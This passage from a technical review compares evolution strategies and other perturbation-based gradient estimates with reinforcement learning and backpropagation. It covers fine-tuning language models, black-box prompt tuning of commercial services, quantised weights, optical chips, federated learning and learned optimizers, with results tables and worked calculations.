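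*Beyond the Best Guess* reports the same pattern for models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. ES typically overtakes reinforcement learning once the model gives more than two answers. The ES models also did better when the final answer was chosen by a vote among those answers, and voting doesn't require a way to check each one. For models trained on the harder MATH problems, the study compared its ES runs with published reinforcement learning models, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

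Small populations seem to work better in larger models. Ba and colleagues found that cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the reward after 300 updates on GSM8K by 0.035 for a model with half a billion weights and by only 0.003 for one with three billion. This fits the finding in *Neural Thickets* that random changes do less damage to larger models.

### Tasks with many turns

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of length directly with Sudoku puzzles that a four-billion-weight model had to fill in one cell per turn. The model received a score only at the end. The table gives the share of puzzles solved after training, with the better of two GRPO runs. Agentic ESOpt is their version of ES, which makes the perturbations smaller over time:

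| Empty cells | PPO | GRPO | ES with constant noise | Agentic ESOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 56.3% | 67.7% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 53.1% |

ES overtook GRPO as the puzzles became longer, as the variance argument predicts. On puzzles with 15 empty cells, Agentic ESOpt used 9.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and took 9.4 hours, while GRPO used 10.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and took 19 hours on the same four GPUs. ES was faster here despite scoring four times as many attempts, perhaps because each turn was at most 64 tokens long, so generating text took less of the time.

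The evidence for a length effect is weak. The test set had only 32 puzzles, so the lead of 12.5 points amounts to four puzzles. Sampling more varied attempts during training raised GRPO's result from 30.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 10.4 points. With constant noise, ES led GRPO by about two points, well within the spread of the results. Puzzles with more empty cells are also harder in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

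Agentic ESOpt also did better than GRPO on mathematics problems with a calculation tool. It raised accuracy from 63.0% to 76.8%, compared with 68.8% for GRPO, and used about half the FLOPs by Zheng and colleagues' count. They then used it to train all the weights of a 27-billion-weight model to use websites, on four 80-gigabyte GPUs, and the model's success rate rose from 29.5% to 36.2%. They had no GRPO run for comparison because training all the weights with GRPO was impractical on the same hardware.

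### Forgetting and the random walk

ES moves the weights much further than GRPO does. In the experiments of Hoy and colleagues, the distance from the original weights was 87 to 107 times as large, and a short calculation shows that nearly all of it was noise. An ES update with normalised scores has a squared length of about η²d/n. If successive updates are unrelated, their squared lengths add up, so after k updates the distance is about

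√(η²dk/n)

With η = 0.00075, four billion weights, a population of 30 and 100 updates, the formula gives a distance of 87, close to the measured 87.3. After 400 updates over four tasks, it gives 173, and Hoy and colleagues measured the same distance. GRPO had moved only 1.8 by then and had broadly similar accuracy on the tasks.

Noise in directions that are flat for one task can still damage other abilities. Over those four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. With 300 updates per task instead of 100, ES sharply reduced accuracy on tasks the model had learned earlier. Abdi and colleagues saw a similar decline when training on a single task. Their ES model stopped improving on Countdown after about 200 updates, but its accuracy on HellaSwag,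 a test of common sense, continued to fall and ended about 10% below its peak.

Ba and colleagues found little general forgetting, although ES moved their models about 40 times as far as GRPO did. They suggest that the model in the study by Abdi and colleagues had overfitted to its 200 training examples. When they reset many of the smallest weight changes to zero, accuracy on the training task stayed about the same, which supports the view that most of the movement isn't useful. According to the formula, a larger population would reduce the drift from each update but require more answers per update. Stopping when the reward levels off needs no extra answers and avoids the part of the random walk that brings no further gain.

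## Where else is estimation by perturbation a sensible choice?

Backpropagation loses much of its advantage in several settings besides training on rewards and fine-tuning with hardly any spare memory. The exact gradient may be unavailable, useless for training, or too large to send between machines. Perturbation is then worth considering, especially if the search covers only a few thousand dimensions. But in some of these settings researchers have found a way to use backpropagation, and it often works better.

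### Models behind an interface

Many companies let customers run a model without giving them its weights. A customer can't run a backward pass, but can still change the input, score the output and search for an input that makes the model better at a task.

In *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) tuned a prompt for RoBERTa-large made of 50 vectors instead of words. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so the prompt has 51,200 dimensions. They searched only 500 dimensions and used a fixed random matrix to turn those 500 numbers into a full prompt. Their search method, CMA-ES, repeatedly draws 20 candidates from a Gaussian distribution, then moves the distribution toward the best ones and adjusts its shape. With a budget of 8,000 calls, each scoring a batch of texts, this did better than tuning the prompt or the whole model by backpropagation. They had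 only a few labelled examples per task, so the methods with exact gradients may have overfitted.

Recent work mostly uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *ZIP*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compressed an eight-token prompt to 417 trainable numbers. With 5,000 queries per task, average accuracy on 13 image classification tasks was 63.4%, compared with 57.3% for a prompt written by hand. They also found that plain zeroth-order training got slower and less accurate as they raised the number of prompt tokens from 1 to 8 to 64, while ordinary gradient descent benefited from a moderate increase.

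*ZOMP* (Ghiasvand, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached 68.2% on the same 13 tasks with the same number of queries. It inserts prompts into nine layers of both the image half and the text half of CLIP. Each prompt is a product of two thin matrices, whose rank rises from one to four after a fifth of the queries. Since CLIP uses vectors of 768 numbers for images and 512 for text, the search has about 11,600 dimensions at first and 46,200 later. The whole run measures only 2,500 slopes, so it can succeed only if most of those dimensions hardly matter. The control runs support this, because keeping the rank at one or at four throughout gave the same accuracy, 67.3%, even though rank four has four times as many dimensions.

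Exact gradients still do better where they are available. In a test of matching photographs with captions, the first match was correct on average 42.8% of the time without tuning, 46.4% with ZOMP and 51.5% with backpropagation on the same kind of prompt. Backpropagation made 640 updates, each taking as much compute as two forward passes because the weights were frozen. It therefore used about a quarter of ZOMP's compute for more than twice the gain. ZOMP used 1.3 gigabytes of memory, while backpropagation used 15.5.

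### What happens with commercial services

ZOMP and the method of Sun and colleagues both need an interface that lets users insert vectors into the model, but commercial services usually accept only text and images. Two older methods, BAR and BlackVIP, work under this restriction by learning changes to the image's pixels. Park and colleagues count about 38,000 trained parameters for BAR and about 10,000 for BlackVIP.

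Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, compared both methods with their own, AReS, on classifying satellite images, with 16 training images for each of ten classes. AReS sends each training image to the service once, trains a small layer on top of a local image model to imitate the service's answers, then tunes the input to the local model by backpropagation. After that, it no longer needs the service.

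| Method | LLaVA (open model) | Clarifai (commercial service) | GPT-4o | Total cost with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 40.1% | not possible | 59.4% | $14.60 |
| BAR | 34.1% | 68.1% | 59.1% | $72.20 |
| BlackVIP | 39.4% | 72.1% | 60.1% | $101.00 |
| AReS | 73.1% | 83.2% | 87.2% | $0.30 |

Perturbation barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think the model is so robust that small changes to the pixels barely affect its output, which leaves the search with almost no signal. The budget was also small. At the price they paid per image, BlackVIP's $86 of training bought about 48,000 image evaluations, compared with roughly ten million for LLaVA. But BlackVIP didn't improve LLaVA either, so a larger budget might not have helped.

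Much of AReS's accuracy comes from the local model, and AReS does not really improve the service itself. In a separate test on the same images, with CLIP as the service, the local model reached 80.1% when trained without the service, and AReS reached 85.7%. The approach also fails when the service is much better than any available local model. On photographs of food, AReS scored 68.8%, while CLIP scored 85.9% with no tuning.

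Counting queries can make perturbation look cheaper than it is. Papers such as *ZIP* and *ZOMP* count a whole batch as one query, but services charge for each image. With batches of 128 images, 5,000 queries are 640,000 image evaluations, which would cost about $1,150 at the GPT-4o price above.

A similar alternative exists for language models. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, train a small local model by backpropagation and add the resulting change in its output scores to the large model's scores. Training works best if it also uses the large model's scores, which normally requires a call for every example at every step. They instead query the large model on about 1% of the examples, fit a statistical model that predicts its scores on the rest, and make a real call only when the prediction is too uncertain. Average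 accuracy rose from 55.9% to 86.9%, with 1.38% of the calls that the earlier method needed. The method requires a service that reveals its output scores.

### Black boxes inside a larger program

Sometimes a single component, such as a physics simulator that nobody can differentiate, prevents backpropagation. If the trainable part is small, measuring each weight's effect on the loss separately may be better than random perturbation.

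*DeepZero* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared perturbing one weight at a time with perturbing along random directions on small image classifiers, using as many measurements per update as the network had weights. With 12,610 weights, accuracy was 77.0% with exact gradients, 77.0% with one weight perturbed at a time and 68.4% with random directions. Random directions did worse because they overlap, so even one per weight doesn't recover the whole gradient.

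Changing one weight at a time also saves compute. The layers below that weight give the same output, so the program can store it and rerun only the layers above. For larger networks, Chen and colleagues use a few random perturbations to estimate which weights matter, then measure the gradient for only those weights. Their ResNet-20, a standard small image classifier, reached 86.94% on CIFAR-10 when trained from scratch. They also trained a network that corrects the errors of a physics solver running inside the training loop. They say their method is not meant to train networks of every size.

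When measurements use most of the resources, a program can also divide them unevenly among training examples. In *FLOPS*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give more perturbations to examples whose gradient estimates are noisier. Suppose one perturbation gives a variance of 1 for one example and 9 for another, and the two examples share eight perturbations. An equal split gives a total variance of 1/4 + 9/4 = 2.5. Giving two to the first example and six to the second reduces the total to 1/2 + 9/6 = 2. With a method of this kind, they fine-tuned image transformers on ImageNet using as few as 20 queries per example.

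### Weights stored as small integers

Quantised models store each weight as a small integer times a scale shared by a group of weights. With a scale of 0.1, a stored 3 means 0.3. If the optimizer tries to add 0.001, the result rounds back to 0.3 and the stored integer stays at 3. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist, so the exact gradient gives no information about which integers to change. Engineers usually treat rounding as if it left numbers unchanged during the backward pass, which gives a usable but incorrect gradient.

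Perturbation doesn't need that pretence, because it measures the loss of the quantised network itself. *QuZO* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and reports better results than training with approximate gradients at the same low precision, on models with 1.3 and 7 billion weights. These experiments simulated the low-precision arithmetic, so they don't show how fast or efficient the method would be on a real chip. The integer-only model that EGGROLL trained from scratch used actual integer arithmetic, but it had only about 4.9 million weights.

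Shang and colleagues perturb the scales and keep the integers fixed. If a group holds the integers 3, −2 and 7, raising its scale from 0.1 to 0.11 changes the weights from (0.3, −0.2, 0.7) to (0.33, −0.22, 0.77). With one scale for every 128 weights, a model with 7 billion quantised weights has about 55 million scales. They fine-tuned 4-bit models with 7 to 8 billion weights about as well as MeZO fine-tuned the unquantised versions, and a 2-bit model with 13 billion weights fitted on a 24-gigabyte GPU.

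They also limit the size of each measured slope, because training often collapsed without the limit. They describe the limited estimate as still unbiased, but with Gaussian noise it is too short on average. If 90% of the slopes fall within the limit, the average estimate has the true gradient's direction and 90% of its length. The shorter length does little harm, since a higher learning rate can make up for it.

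The loss changes smoothly with the scales, so backpropagation could compute their derivatives exactly. The reason to perturb them instead is to save memory. A gradient can be a useful guide even for the integers. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) uses an approximate gradient to propose changes to the stored integers, then measures the real loss of each candidate and keeps the best. This method improved 4-bit models on reasoning and instruction-following tasks.

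### Chips that only run forward passes

Phones have processors built for inference, and the software for them often can't run a backward pass, though the chip itself may be able to. When only adapters are trained, backpropagation with checkpointing multiplies by the frozen weights in three steps: the forward pass, the recomputation, and passing the error signal back through the layers. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a system that runs all three on the phone's inference processor, using the copy of the weights already there for inference. The ordinary processor handles the adapters and the optimizer. The system works on two Snapdragon platforms with models from the Qwen and Llama families.

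Perturbation is also a sensible choice for optical chips, which multiply by letting light interfere in a network of channels. Small manufacturing errors make each chip behave differently from its design, so a gradient computed from the design is the gradient of a slightly different network. Perturbation avoids this problem because it uses measurements of the chip itself, which include the effects of those errors.

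So far the networks are tiny. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) describes a network with 1,796 adjustable parameters that recognises handwritten digits with a peak accuracy of 94.49%. Backpropagation on a computer does most of the training, and the two-point estimator then fine-tunes the result. Nobody has built the chip yet, so the fine-tuning ran on a simulator. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) also uses an emulated optical network, which has two layers. The method gives each layer its own objective, so no error signal has to cross the whole network, and it finds the gradients using only forward evaluations.

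Light can also carry the error signal backward. A review, *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), lists an optical version of backpropagation that reached 92.19% on handwritten digits and a chip that reached 96.33% with direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to every layer through fixed random connections. But optical backpropagation requires the chip to monitor the light's intensity throughout the network at every training step, as *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) explains. A perturbation method needs to read only the output, so the chip can be simpler. The extra measurements it needs may well be practical with fewer than 2,000 parameters and very fast forward passes.

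### Training across many weak devices

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and exchange only updates. Each device could compute a gradient, but sending it may take too long. For OPT-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion weights, *Converge Faster, Talk Less* (2025) puts the usual communication at one to five terabytes per device.

Devices can exchange seeds and scores instead, as GPUs can, and *SeedFlood* (2026) does this in networks with no central server. A seed and a score take eight bytes together, four each, while the gradient takes 2.6 gigabytes in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100 devices each test one perturbation per round, every device receives 800 bytes per round. That would add up to 16 megabytes over 20,000 rounds, whereas sending and receiving full gradients would reach five terabytes after about 1,000 rounds.

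Each device then has to rebuild every device's perturbations, which means generating 130 billion random numbers per round for 100 devices. If generating and adding a number takes 22 operations, that is about 3 × 10¹² operations. Measuring the device's own pair of losses on 16 texts of 200 tokens takes about 17 × 10¹², so rebuilding adds about a sixth to that. With 1,000 devices, rebuilding would take more compute than the measurements. A device that was switched off also has to replay the updates it missed.

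Exact gradients can be small too if the devices train only adapters. An adapter with 100,000 weights takes 200 kilobytes each way per round, or 400 megabytes in total over 1,000 rounds. That is 25 times as much as the seeds and scores in the example, but most connections can handle it, and the devices avoid thousands of extra rounds. Seeds and scores therefore make the most sense when the connection is very slow or when all the weights have to change.

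Newer methods are designed to need fewer rounds or less memory on each device. *Converge Faster, Talk Less* adds an estimate of the loss's curvature without sending more data. By letting devices train different parts of the model, *ZorBA* (2026) reduced GPU memory use by up to 62% and converged faster than other zeroth-order methods.

### Computations where exact gradients explode

Some computations apply the same parameters repeatedly. If each step multiplies a small change by 1.1, then 1,000 steps multiply it by about 10⁴¹. Backpropagation gives the correct derivative with little compute, but the derivative describes such a tiny neighbourhood that it is useless for choosing a parameter update, even though the loss may have a clear trend over a wider range.

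A loss with one weight shows the problem:

L(w) = w² + 0.01 sin(1000w)

The sine changes the loss by at most 0.01, so on a graph it is a faint ripple on a parabola. But the slope of the loss is 2w + 10 cos(1000w). Near w = 1, it swings between −8 and 12 within a distance of 0.006, while the parabola's own slope is about 2. Gradient descent with small steps gets stuck in the nearest dip.

Evolution strategies follow the slope of the loss averaged over Gaussian perturbations of size ε. For this loss, the average is

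w² + ε² + 0.01 e^(−(1000ε)²/2) sin(1000w)

With ε = 0.005, the exponential factor is about 0.000004. This shrinks the ripple's effect on the slope from 10 to 0.00004, leaving the slope of the parabola. With ε = 0.0001, the factor is 0.995 and there is almost no smoothing, so the perturbations have to be larger than the ripples. Even with ε = 0.005, the ripple can shift a single measured slope at w = 1 by about 1, and only averaging removes this error.

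Smoothing the loss works best with few parameters. In a very large model, perturbations big enough to smooth out the ripples could also move the weights into regions where the loss behaves quite differently.

### Learned optimizers

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that replaces a rule such as Adam. It takes another network's gradients and computes the changes to that network's weights. Evaluating a learned optimizer requires running it for hundreds or thousands of training steps, and its loss then has this kind of rough surface.

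Ordinary ES would wait for the full run before making one update. Persistent evolution strategies divide the run into short windows and update the optimizer after each one. The program keeps two copies of the inner training running, one with noise added to the optimizer's weights and one with the same noise subtracted, and draws new noise for every window. Each copy's state depends on all the noise so far, so the program multiplies the difference in loss by the sum of that noise. This makes the estimate right on average, but the growing sum adds variance.

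In *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (2023), Li, Harrison and colleagues proved that, under a simplifying assumption, drawing the noise once and reusing it for the whole run is best. They tested this on a learned optimizer with 1,762 weights, which had to train a small image classifier for 1,000 steps. Persistent evolution strategies (ES) took 5 times as long to reach a loss that noise reuse reached early on, and ordinary ES took 9 times as long. Every method based on automatic differentiation did worse than the ES methods.

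They found the same when trying to recover two unknown parameters of the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, from 2,000 steps of observations. Backpropagation would normally have no trouble with only two parameters, so its failure here must come from the shape of the loss, not the number of parameters.

Persistent ES is still used for larger tasks. *Celo2* (2026) relies on it to train learned optimizers that can match or beat Adam on a variety of problems. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) saves partly trained networks and resumes training them later, so that the optimizer also learns from the late stages of long runs. It tests the resulting optimizers on ImageNet and language modelling. The networks in these tests can be large because the optimizer trains them with exact gradients, and perturbation is used only to train the optimizer.

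| Setting | Why backpropagation falls short | Largest search shown to work |
|---|---|---|
| Service that accepts internal prompts | Customers can't run a backward pass | About 46,000 numbers |
| Service that accepts only images and text | Customers can't run a backward pass | About 38,000 numbers on CLIP, with almost no gain on GPT-4o |
| Black box inside a larger program | One component has no usable derivative | About 12,600 weights, measured one at a time |
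| Integer weights | Rounding has a derivative of zero | 4.9 million weights from scratch |
| Scales of a quantised model | Storing activations takes too much memory | About 55 million scales in fine-tuning |
| Optical chips | Each chip differs from its design | 1,796 parameters, in simulation |
| Many devices on slow connections | Gradients are too large to send | 1.3 billion weights in fine-tuning |
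| Long or chaotic computations | Exact gradients explode | 1,762 weights |
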